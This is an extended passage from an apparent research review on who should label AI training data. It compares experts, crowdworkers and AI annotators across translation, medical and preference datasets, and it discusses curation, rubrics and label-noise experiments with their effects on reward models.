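Translation requires more specialized skill, and a professional can often point to the exact words that are wrong. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same news translations from 0 to 6, with the surrounding document in view. The translations were from English to German and Chinese to English, with ten versions of each text, some by human translators and the rest by machines. As a check, a separate group of professionals marked individual errors and how serious each was. The table gives the rankings of four of the Chinese-to-English versions.

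| Version | Crowdworkers | Professionals, same scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human translation B | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| THUNLP (machine) | 1st | 7th | 7th |

The crowdworkers' average scores for the ten versions were all between 4.83 and 5.11, so chance could account for some of their ranking. Careless rating would also blur real differences. But carelessness doesn't explain why crowdworkers gave higher average scores than professionals to all twenty versions across the two language pairs, since random ratings would have pulled such high scores toward the middle of the scale. The crowdworkers seem to have missed errors that professionals noticed, and more ratings from the same crowd would not have revealed them. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a similar pattern in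 an earlier project covering 11 languages, where crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. Later experiments examine this leniency more directly, using text that is assertive but wrong.

Crowdworkers also seemed to prefer literal translations. For one of the English-to-German versions, linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as possible. Professionals ranked this paraphrase above all seven machine translations, but crowdworkers ranked it below two of them.

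The check was not fully independent, because professional translators also marked the errors and may share tastes that other readers lack. But they had to identify specific mistakes, which anyone who knows both languages can verify. This makes the translation study much stronger evidence for expertise than a difference between two groups' scores alone.

Professionals still differed widely. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), pairwise agreement between translators who marked errors was about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. In Freitag and colleagues' data, the harshest Chinese-to-English translator recorded an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. This gap is larger than the one between machine translations (5.33 points on average) and human translations (3.53).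 A developer who had different professionals rate different systems could therefore score a system too low because its rater was strict. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking requires about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Experts may make fewer systematic errors, but developers still need many expert labels to average out the random ones.

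In medicine, too, a layperson may be unable to recognize a serious error. OpenAI researchers developed HealthBench, a test of medical answers, with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the test. Physicians varied in how closely their grades matched their colleagues' grades. The model GPT-4.1 graded the same answers, and its agreement with physicians ranked between the 51st and 88th percentiles of physicians, depending on the topic. This shows that an AI grader can agree with physicians as closely as a typical physician does, but because all the human graders were physicians, the project doesn't measure how much medical training improves grading.

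### Preference pairs without a known answer

Most preference pairs have no known correct answer and no list of marked errors. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each comparison on a five-point scale. The dataset's creators had screened the experts for knowledge of the field.

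Each item had only two experts and two crowdworkers, so there was no majority when a pair disagreed, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these items. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

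Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, because items on which people agree are probably easier. Across all 10,461 items, however, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how split votes are treated. Counting every split as a tie gives the lowest figure, because it adds no reversals to the original 265 or so but divides them by a larger total. Settling splits in favor of whichever answer appeared first gives the highest, because it creates many artificial winners.

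A more serious problem is that individual variation alone could produce differences of this size. Suppose experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, and on every item 65% of people would choose one label, 25% a second and 10% a third. Two people would then disagree 50.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the experts did. If we drew two pairs from this population and kept only the items on which the members of each pair agreed with each other, the two pairs' labels would still differ 25.5% of the time. Real items vary in how contested they are, which would lower this figure. But without comparing two pairs of experts, or two pairs of crowdworkers, we can't tell how much of the 23.6% is due to expertise.

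Jha's second comparison reinforces this doubt. It uses MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues recruited 58 annotators at about $35 an hour and considered them experts because most were graduate students, a much looser standard than tested knowledge of each subject. These annotators agreed with one another on 63% to 67% of judgments with ties included and 81% to 82% with ties excluded. Jha compared them with the researchers who created the benchmark, using 246 items on which each group was unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. They differed about as much as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, although neither group consisted of crowdworkers.

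AI judges provide better evidence that MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers differ in their judgments. Jha had three openly available models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judge 2,500 of the pairs with the answers in both orders. On items where a judge's verdict didn't depend on the order, it agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts'. The gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, and they should have been near zero if the groups were interchangeable. With all items included, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the range of uncertainty reached zero.

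The cause is unclear. Jha suggests that the AI judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but did not test this. The experts may also have been less consistent than the crowdworkers, which would lower anyone's agreement with them. Either way, a developer will probably find higher agreement when checking an AI annotator against crowd labels than against expert labels. Neither check would have been very reassuring in this study, because the AI judges matched each group only about half the time and reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items when the order of the answers changed.

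### Why average rankings hide these differences

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by win rate, first with the experts' labels and then with the crowdworkers', and the rankings were identical. They were also identical for the six models in MT-Bench. Experts and crowdworkers can disagree on individual comparisons and still give a model the same win rate, because the disagreements can cancel out. For example, if switching from experts to crowdworkers reverses 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons, turning 46 wins into losses and 46 losses into wins, its win rate does not change.

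In MultiPref, the reversals did not cancel completely. Switching between experts and crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Most models ranked next to each other were far enough apart to stay in order, but the closest two were 0.8 points apart and had an estimated 38% chance of trading places. The chance that at least one of the six models would change rank was 28%.

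Rankings on longer leaderboards are more likely to change because the models are closer together. If the models were evenly spaced across the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would change rank would rise to 0.86 for ten models and 0.9997 for twenty. These estimates assume that the changes in win rate are independent and roughly normally distributed, and six models are too few to test this properly. Even a near-certain change may be only two almost equal models trading places, which would not make the whole list useless. Because shorter rankings change less easily, a stable ranking of six models is little evidence that experts and crowdworkers agree on individual pairs.

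A reward model learns from individual pairs, so all 92 reversed labels affect its training. Even if the reversals cancel out for every model on a leaderboard, they may follow a pattern in the answers. For example, crowdworkers might favor longer answers, and each model might write the longer answer in half of its comparisons. This preference would add about as many wins to each model's total as it removed, leaving the ranking unchanged. But the reward model would be trained on labels that favor longer answers, so it would learn to reward length.

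Jha conjectures that differences between annotator groups affect reward models, but did not train any reward models. Other researchers have run training experiments on MultiPref in which they sent some pairs to people and others to AI annotators.

### Lack of knowledge, carelessness and values

If annotators disagree because they hold different values, each annotator's own judgments should still be consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 annotators from a graduate computer-science course to choose the better answer in a pair and, at a separate time, to score each answer individually. Two annotators judged each of the 720 pairs. When choosing directly, they agreed 59% of the time. An annotator's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores only 60% of the time.

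Agreement was 0.40 between people and 0.50 within one person after correcting for chance and treating opposite choices as a worse mismatch than a choice against a tie, so individuals were somewhat more consistent than the raw figures suggest. Still, much of the disagreement cannot reflect settled differences in values. It also did not come mainly from a fixed set of difficult items, since only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so annotators may have used different standards on different occasions.

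Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found more extreme inconsistency. One annotator in the PRISM dataset scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had been confused or inattentive in four. They saw a genuine but unsettled preference in only one case. The researchers relied on their own reading to categorize the cases and had chosen them for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not describe annotation in general.

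Ghafouri and colleagues also studied what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. They simulated panels of five raters drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, using the consistent half flipped 17 labels (11.3%) and using the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure probably combines the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Li and colleagues deliberately favored borderline prompts, so filtering would probably flip fewer labels in ordinary data.

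The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering would make the labels stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues counted raters as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of their own ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Filtering could therefore remove a careful rater who distinguishes a chemistry student's question from a poisoner's, and keep one who condemns every question about poison. The researchers did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

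Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms appears to reflect lasting differences between people. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. These and other measured traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the prompts. Even so, safety models predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual raters. Removing people whose judgments are unusual but stable would discard information about these differences.

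Developers can begin to separate these causes by giving annotators some items again after a delay. People who were careless or had no real opinion will often change their answers, and averaging more labels should help with their errors if the errors are independent. People who lack knowledge, hold different values or have misunderstood the instructions will usually give the same answers again. Clearer instructions are the remedy for misunderstandings, such as taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

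For the answers that remain stable, the developer can show the annotator relevant evidence, such as a worked solution or a marked translation error. An annotator who lacked knowledge should then change the label, while one with different values may understand the evidence and still keep the label. Zheng and colleagues did something similar, showing annotators GPT-4's judgment whenever it contradicted their own. The annotators considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably noticed a mistake, but others may have deferred to a persuasive explanation, so annotators should be able to verify the evidence themselves, as a translator can by checking a marked error against the original text. For a borderline judgment about harm, there may be nothing comparable to check, and hiring experts would then change whose values the labels reflect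 without making the labels more correct.

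## Training experiments that change who labels the data or how

Experts and crowdworkers may choose different answers, but a developer needs to know whether the difference changes the finished model. The most direct test is to keep the examples and training method the same, change who labels the examples or how, and compare the resulting models. Experiments that change only the annotators' knowledge are hard to find. Most experiments instead give the same annotators better tools, replace people with AI models, or ask specialists to correct an AI model's work. Better procedures produced large gains in some of these experiments, but the gain from specialist knowledge remains uncertain.

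### The same annotators with better tools

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how much annotators' working conditions matter. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 out of 100 on several benchmarks, which check whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The same annotators then checked three more sets of preference pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model with each set.

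| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no extra labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus written guidance on each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

AI models wrote the guidance, which covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge that particular pair. Under the full protocol, annotators also had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult leading AI models about anything else, but they were not allowed to let a model make the decision.

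The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the three sets contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Checking alone may therefore have achieved nothing, and the guidance added only 0.7 points. The tools added another 2.1 points, which is more than the differences between the sets can explain.

Because the same people worked under all three conditions, differences in their expertise cannot explain the result. But tools can supply knowledge that annotators lack, by letting them look up a drug interaction they don't know or run a program to reveal a bug they didn't spot. Looking things up also takes time, so the tools may have helped partly by making annotators slow down. The experiment shows that a developer can get much better labels from the people it already employs, but not whether specialists with the same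 tools would have done better still. Liu and colleagues found some pairs that non-specialists could not easily judge, and they considered AI models with tools the only practical alternative to paying for experts.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

This experiment covered one round of a much larger project that curated 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Curation means checking, correcting or removing labeled examples before training. Fewer than 20 trained annotators and some of the researchers worked on the project for about nine months. At their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, they would have labeled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the total. The paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000 for the number they labeled.

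AI models extended these few human judgments to the rest of the data. In the first stage, which ran for eight rounds, people labeled some pairs and AI annotators labeled others. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. To focus new labels on the kinds of pairs the reward model misjudged, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the pool of unchecked data each time it chose the wrong answer. When it chose correctly, they retrieved fewer pairs the more confident it was, such as four if it gave the right answer a probability of 60% and one if it gave 95%. AI annotators then labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. Several models voted several times on each pair.

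In the second stage, which involved no people, the researchers trained another reward model on the human labels alone. They kept an existing label if both this model and either the first-stage reward model or the AI annotators agreed with it. About 26 million pairs remained after the whole process.

Liu and colleagues tried several versions of the first round to see which parts of the procedure mattered. Filtering new pairs with AI annotators alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points, and showing the AI annotators similar human-labeled pairs added another 0.9. Together, these two gains equal the 3.2 points gained under the full protocol in the tools experiment, so part of that gain probably came from AI annotators imitating better human examples.

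The researchers also had different kinds of annotators relabel the human-checked pairs. AI models alone matched the original human label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People without AI tools matched it on 81% and 76%. AI models given similar human-labeled pairs reached 93% and 84%, but this comparison favors them because their examples came from the same set of labels they had to match. The original annotators had also used AI tools.

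People without tools beat unaided AI models by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. This suggests that developers should reserve people for subjective questions and send factual ones to AI models with tools. The researchers' experience partly supports this, as they found AI models more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and programming. But they gave annotators objective, uncontroversial pairs first, because many of the others were too ambiguous for anyone to label with confidence. The agreement figures compare labels rather than trained models, so they don't show which division of the work is best.

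### More data, with and without curation

Liu and colleagues tracked the reward model's score as they added data from an early, 16-million-pair version of the dataset. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs never raised the score above that of the model trained only on the small starting set. Adding curated pairs raised it throughout, especially in the second stage, when they added most of the data. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

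They also trained reward models on dozens of existing public preference datasets, one at a time and then all together. The best single dataset yielded a score of 69.4, slightly higher than the 68.9 from the combination.

Many of the uncurated labels were wrong. The final reward model scored 85.8 when trained on the 26 million curated pairs, and adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 88.6. Reversing random labels would have made no difference, so most of these labels must have been wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

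These figures help explain why uncurated data added so little. If they held for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, about 41% of the original labels would have been wrong. By the earlier rule for random errors, each original label would be worth only about 3% of a clean one. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the filter's confidence may have varied across the discarded pairs, and real errors aren't random. But even at a much lower error rate, the extra 12 million pairs would have been far less useful than 12 million clean ones.

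The results may exaggerate the benefit of curation, because annotators also discarded pairs when they could not tell which answer was better. The researchers noticed that the benchmarks also seem to consist mostly of pairs with a clear winner. A reward model trained on clear cases may therefore do better on these tests than on the ambiguous choices users often face.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a better reward model produces a better language model. They trained two open models with reinforcement learning, using either their new reward model or its predecessor, which had the same number of parameters. The figures are averages over four tests of open-ended answers.

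| Language model | After SFT | With the old reward model | With the new reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 31.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.9 | 52.3 |

The old reward model made Llama slightly worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning, while the new one made it much better. The new reward model was trained on far more data, which was also cleaner, so the comparison doesn't show how much curation contributed. It also doesn't show how much of the 3.2-point gain from guidance and tools would have carried over to a finished language model.

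### One model for each source of labels

Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024) compared sources of labels more directly in *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*. The task was to read a customer review and list what the product can be used for, such as "research" for an e-reader. The researchers, two commercial labeling companies, and the AI models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each labeled the same 2,000 Amazon reviews. The researchers then trained a copy of the same small language model on each of the five sets of labels and tested every copy on another 2,000 reviews.

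| Source of labels | Overall score | Noticing that a review mentions a use | Naming the use correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| The researchers | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Company A | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Company B | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

GPT-4 and the researchers did not differ significantly in overall score, but both companies did significantly worse than every other source. This seems to be mainly because both companies left out uses. The researchers found a use in about 30% of the training reviews, while Company A found one in 24% and Company B in 18%. Models trained on the companies' labels also predicted fewer uses.

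The paper calls the researchers experts, but they were experts only in the task they had invented. They wrote the guidelines and labeled both the test set and one of the training sets, so a company that interpreted "use" more narrowly would lose points even if it applied its interpretation perfectly. GPT-4 also benefited from the researchers' judgment, because they chose its instructions by testing several versions on 252 reviews they had labeled. The experiment is good evidence that models learn their annotators' interpretation of a task, but weak evidence about subject knowledge, because understanding what an e-reader is for requires no special knowledge.

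GPT-4's advantage in noticing uses may come from consistency. When six people labeled the same 100 reviews, the average similarity between two people's labels was only 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4's repeated labels had a similarity of 0.97. Seven researchers had each labeled a seventh of the training set, so the model trained on their labels had to learn from a mixture of seven people's habits. But that model was the best at naming a use once it had found one. The researchers attribute this to people putting a use into their own words, while GPT-4 tended to copy phrases from the review.

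### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Instead of replacing unreliable annotators, a developer can try to discount their labels during training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, did this for tasks with a fixed list of possible labels, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, neutral or healthy. Their method needs to know only who supplied each label. It treats each annotator as someone who sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes guesses at random:

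P(label) = q × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − q)/K

Here K is the number of possible labels and q is the annotator's reliability, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the language model and every annotator's q together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Annotators whose labels the model predicts well end up with a high q, and the others with a low one.

To see how this protects the model, suppose it gives "toxic" a probability of 20%, and an annotator chooses "toxic" from the three labels. If q is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.18 + 0.033, and about 84% of the label's probability comes from the case where the annotator knows the answer. If q is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.3, and that share falls to about 6%. The label changes the model about 84% as strongly as in ordinary training in the first case and 6% as strongly in the second, so the reliable annotator's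 label has about 13 times as much influence as the unreliable one's.

The researchers tested the method on real labels from crowdworkers, including judgments of whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks. With one label per comment, ordinary training produced a model that was 84.7% accurate, and the new method produced one that was 92.4% accurate. When the researchers used every available label, accuracy was 84.9% with a majority vote before training, 91.6% with an older statistical method that estimates each annotator's pattern of errors before training, and 93.5% with the new method. Training on correct labels gave 96.3%. In this case, a developer could have recovered most of the accuracy lost to bad labels without hiring better annotators.

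On a similar dataset about toxic comments, majority voting scored 66.6%, below the 70.8% from training on all the labels separately, probably because careless annotators outvoted careful ones. The new method scored 73.1%.

These datasets exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed with the gold labels most and least often (150 of each for the Wikipedia datasets). On a fourth dataset, where trained annotators of similar quality had labeled emotions in Reddit comments, the method changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. A developer that has already screened its annotators well should expect little benefit from the method.

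The method also depends on the language model's existing knowledge. In one simulation with four-option science questions, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. The unreliable two tended to choose the option listed just after the correct one, so that wrong option made up about 42% of the training labels and the correct one about 37%. The largest model nevertheless reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 57.8% after ordinary training and 71.6% with correct labels. It could probably identify the reliable annotator because it could already answer many of the questions correctly, and because "the option after the right one" is an odd rule to learn. A misconception shared by the model and most of the annotators would be much harder to catch, because those annotators' labels would look predictable and an expert who contradicted them would look unreliable.

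### Experiments with physicians

The closest tests of specialist feedback against cheaper alternatives come from medicine. Most use rubrics, each a written list of criteria for grading answers to one question. A typical criterion might be that the answer tells the user when to seek emergency care. During reinforcement learning, an AI model checks each answer against the rubric, and the result serves as the reward.

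For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 medical questions from public chat datasets, each with two answers. For each question, three physicians chose the better answer, and GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that reflected the majority's choice. One physician suggested changes to the draft, and a second checked the result. If they disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. The work involved 111 physicians and took 632 hours, or a little over five minutes per question.

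The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the AI-drafted rubrics, and another copy on the physician-revised rubrics for the same questions.

| Test | Before training | AI-drafted rubrics | Physician-revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard questions | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
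| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Medical language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 |
| Difficult general requests | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

The physicians' revisions improved six of the seven scores. On HealthBench's hard questions, the AI-drafted rubrics alone produced about 90% of the total gain, and the 1.7 points added by the revisions could easily be chance. The revisions mattered more on the full benchmark, where they added 4.1 points, and on medical reasoning, where the drafts alone produced no gain. Lyu and colleagues argue that physician supervision makes safety-critical behavior more consistent, but the safety and ethics score was 3.6 points lower with the revised rubrics.

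The experiment probably understates what physicians contributed, because the AI drafts already reflected the choices of three of them. A comparison that kept physicians out of the cheaper version might have found a larger gap. But some of the gain from revision may have little to do with medicine. Creative writing improved by 4.8 points, which medical knowledge can hardly explain. Two careful readers without medical training might have achieved part of the improvement by removing vague criteria and adding missing ones.

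The physicians' knowledge could also be reused. The researchers grouped recurring criteria from the revised rubrics and worked with physicians to turn them into 119 general principles, such as how to advise a patient when a diagnosis would require a physical examination. GPT-5.1 then used the relevant principles to write new rubrics for the same 7,034 questions. A model trained on these rubrics scored 24.4 on HealthBench's hard questions and 51.1 on all questions, about the same as with rubrics that physicians had revised one by one. Its scores for medical reasoning and language understanding were 3 to 4 points lower. For some purposes, experts may be more useful writing guidance that applies to many cases than grading each case themselves.

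*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also found an advantage for human-written rubrics. It compared models trained on the same expert-level prompts with rubrics written either by people or by the AI model o3-mini. The models trained with human rubrics scored higher on three of four evaluations, by 2.1, 5.4 and 0.7 points, and 0.4 points lower on the other. Because the comparison included no rubrics written by laypeople, it can't show whether the differences came from what the human writers knew or from their being human.

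Experts can also contribute indirectly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), AI models wrote better training rubrics when they could consult a reference answer. A developer might therefore ask a specialist for one good answer and have a model write the rubric.

AI-written rubrics, the cheaper alternative, keep improving, so a gap measured against o3-mini may not last. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had AI models write several rubrics for each task, keep the one that best separated good answers from bad, and then revise it. Across five benchmarks, scores from these rubrics matched scores from expert-written rubrics 9% more closely than the best earlier automatic method did. A model trained on them also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on the strongest alternative AI-written rubrics. Both percentages compare automatic methods with each other, so they don't measure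 how far AI-written rubrics still fall short of expert-written ones as training material.

### AI annotators

Research on replacing human preference labels with AI ones began with general requests rather than specialist questions. According to *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024), Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from AI feedback performed about as well as RLHF on various tasks. In their own experiment, Devanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Zephyr-7B, an open language model, separately on the human and GPT-4 Turbo preferences in an open dataset. They then tested the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10.

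Zephyr scored 6.75 before this training, 6.99 after training on AI preferences and 6.72 after training on human preferences. GPT-4 might favor a model trained on a related model's preferences, so the researchers also asked three people to compare the two trained models' answers without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the AI-trained model's answer in 63 cases and the other model's in 46, with 51 ties. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

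Other results from the same experiment cast doubt on what the test can detect. Models trained on half of the human preferences did better than models trained on all of them, and the score did not rise steadily with more data from either source. When the researchers reversed 75% of the AI labels, the score barely changed, from 6.99 to 6.98. Most of those labels now favored the worse answer, so training should have made the model noticeably worse if it was learning from the choices. Since the test could not distinguish correct labels from mostly reversed ones, it is unlikely to measure the subtler difference between human and AI annotators.

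Training settings also mattered more than the source of the labels. When Devanathan and colleagues adjusted the setting that controls how far DPO moves the model, the version trained on human preferences rose from 6.72 to 7.18, above the version trained on AI preferences with the default setting. With a related training method called IPO, human preferences did better than AI ones from the outset (5.48 to 5.13), though both models were much worse than Zephyr had been before training. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claims that AI preferences are better or that data quality doesn't matter.

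AI models were less convincing substitutes for specialists at that time. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, gave leading models the same written guidelines that experts in finance, biomedicine and law had used. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 67.8% of the time on average. It reached 82.2% on identifying clauses in contracts, but only 44.4% on identifying the function of passages in legal decisions. Asking the model to reason step by step or review its own answer added one or two points. The researchers did not train a model on the AI labels, so the effect of these mistakes on training is unknown.

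Newer models come closer to experts, though not on every task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to grade written answers to clinical problems, using the same rubrics as physicians. On three of the five tasks, the best of three leading commercial models agreed with the physicians' scores at least as often as physicians agreed with one another. But the best model varied by task, so a developer without physicians' scores for comparison would not have known which model to trust. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them only about 30% of the time.

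A few expert labels can correct much of this. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points, and on three of the five tasks it agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. For the diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead of training on them helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

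The fine-tuned model learned to score as these physicians did, including any leniency in their scoring. The researchers did not fine-tune a copy on scores from medical students or laypeople, so they can't say how much of the improvement required medical knowledge. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how the graders used the scale. With only two cases in the training data, the model can't have learned much medicine from the scores.

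An expert can also explain what is wrong with an answer instead of only scoring it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained reward models on written criticism and repeatedly collected new criticism as the language model changed. Over several rounds, the reward models became more accurate and harder to exploit. Another AI model wrote the criticism in place of a human expert, so the experiment tests a way to use scarce feedback better, not the value of human expertise. It covered two tasks, with only one or two training runs for each method.

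### An experiment that would isolate expertise

To find out whether pharmacists' labels are worth their price for training a model to answer questions about medicines, a developer would need pharmacists and laypeople to judge the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions and the same time per pair. Half of each group would have a search engine and AI tools, and the other half would have neither. The results would show how much pharmacists' knowledge helps when people work without tools, and how much of that advantage disappears when laypeople can look things up. The tools experiment by Liu and colleagues covers only the laypeople's half of this comparison because it included no experts.

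The developer would train a copy of the same model on each group's labels, using the same number of labels for each. It would also need several panels of pharmacists and several of laypeople, to check that models from different groups differ more than models from two panels of the same group. Repeating each training run would show how much the scores vary by chance. The final test should use facts that anyone can verify, such as the maximum dose in official prescribing information. If other pharmacists graded the answers by their own preferences, the model trained on pharmacists' labels would have an unfair advantage, as the researchers did in the product-review experiment.

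Another comparison could fix the budget instead of the number of labels. Laypeople would then label many more pairs, but the extra labels would help only to the extent that their mistakes were random.

Some of the data for a simpler version already exists. Lyu and colleagues collected questions with preference labels, mostly from ordinary users, and three physicians then labeled the same pairs of answers. Individual physicians agreed with the original labels on 60% to 64% of pairs. The reported split of votes implies that two physicians agreed with each other on about 70%, which is only modestly higher. Researchers could train one reward model on the original labels and another on a single physician's label for each pair, then compare them on questions with known answers. This comparison would not completely isolate the effect of medical knowledge, because the users had different instructions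 from the physicians and had often written the questions themselves.

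## Training experiments that add known errors to the labels

Researchers can measure the damage from wrong labels by adding the errors themselves, which avoids hiring two groups of annotators. They take labels they treat as correct, make several versions of the dataset with a different known share of labels corrupted in each, train a copy of the same model on each version, and plot how quality falls as the share rises. Only the labels differ between versions, so any loss beyond the usual variation between training runs comes from the errors.

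The weakness of this design is that the researchers invent the errors. Most of them flip labels at random, whereas an annotator who lacks knowledge makes mistakes that depend on the item. The starting labels can also be wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers collected supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems to use as false labels, but 16.4% of them were actually right.

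### Random labels and shifted ratings

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated pairs of answers from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). In some runs they deliberately replaced a share of the ratings with random draws from the seven possible values. In others they moved a share one step up or down, with equal probability. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

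| Share of ratings corrupted | Random ratings | Ratings shifted by one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

A random rating is often right by luck, which makes the reward model seem more tolerant of errors than it is. If the original annotator preferred the first answer, three of the seven possible ratings still favor it, three favor the second and one is a tie. Replacing half of the ratings at random therefore reverses only about 21% of preferences and turns another 7% into ties. If we count a tie as half a reversal, this is equivalent to flipping 25% of ordinary two-way labels. Accuracy fell by 12 points as the equivalent flip rate rose from zero to 37.5%, and by another 19 points as it rose from 37.5% to 50%, where the labels contain no information.

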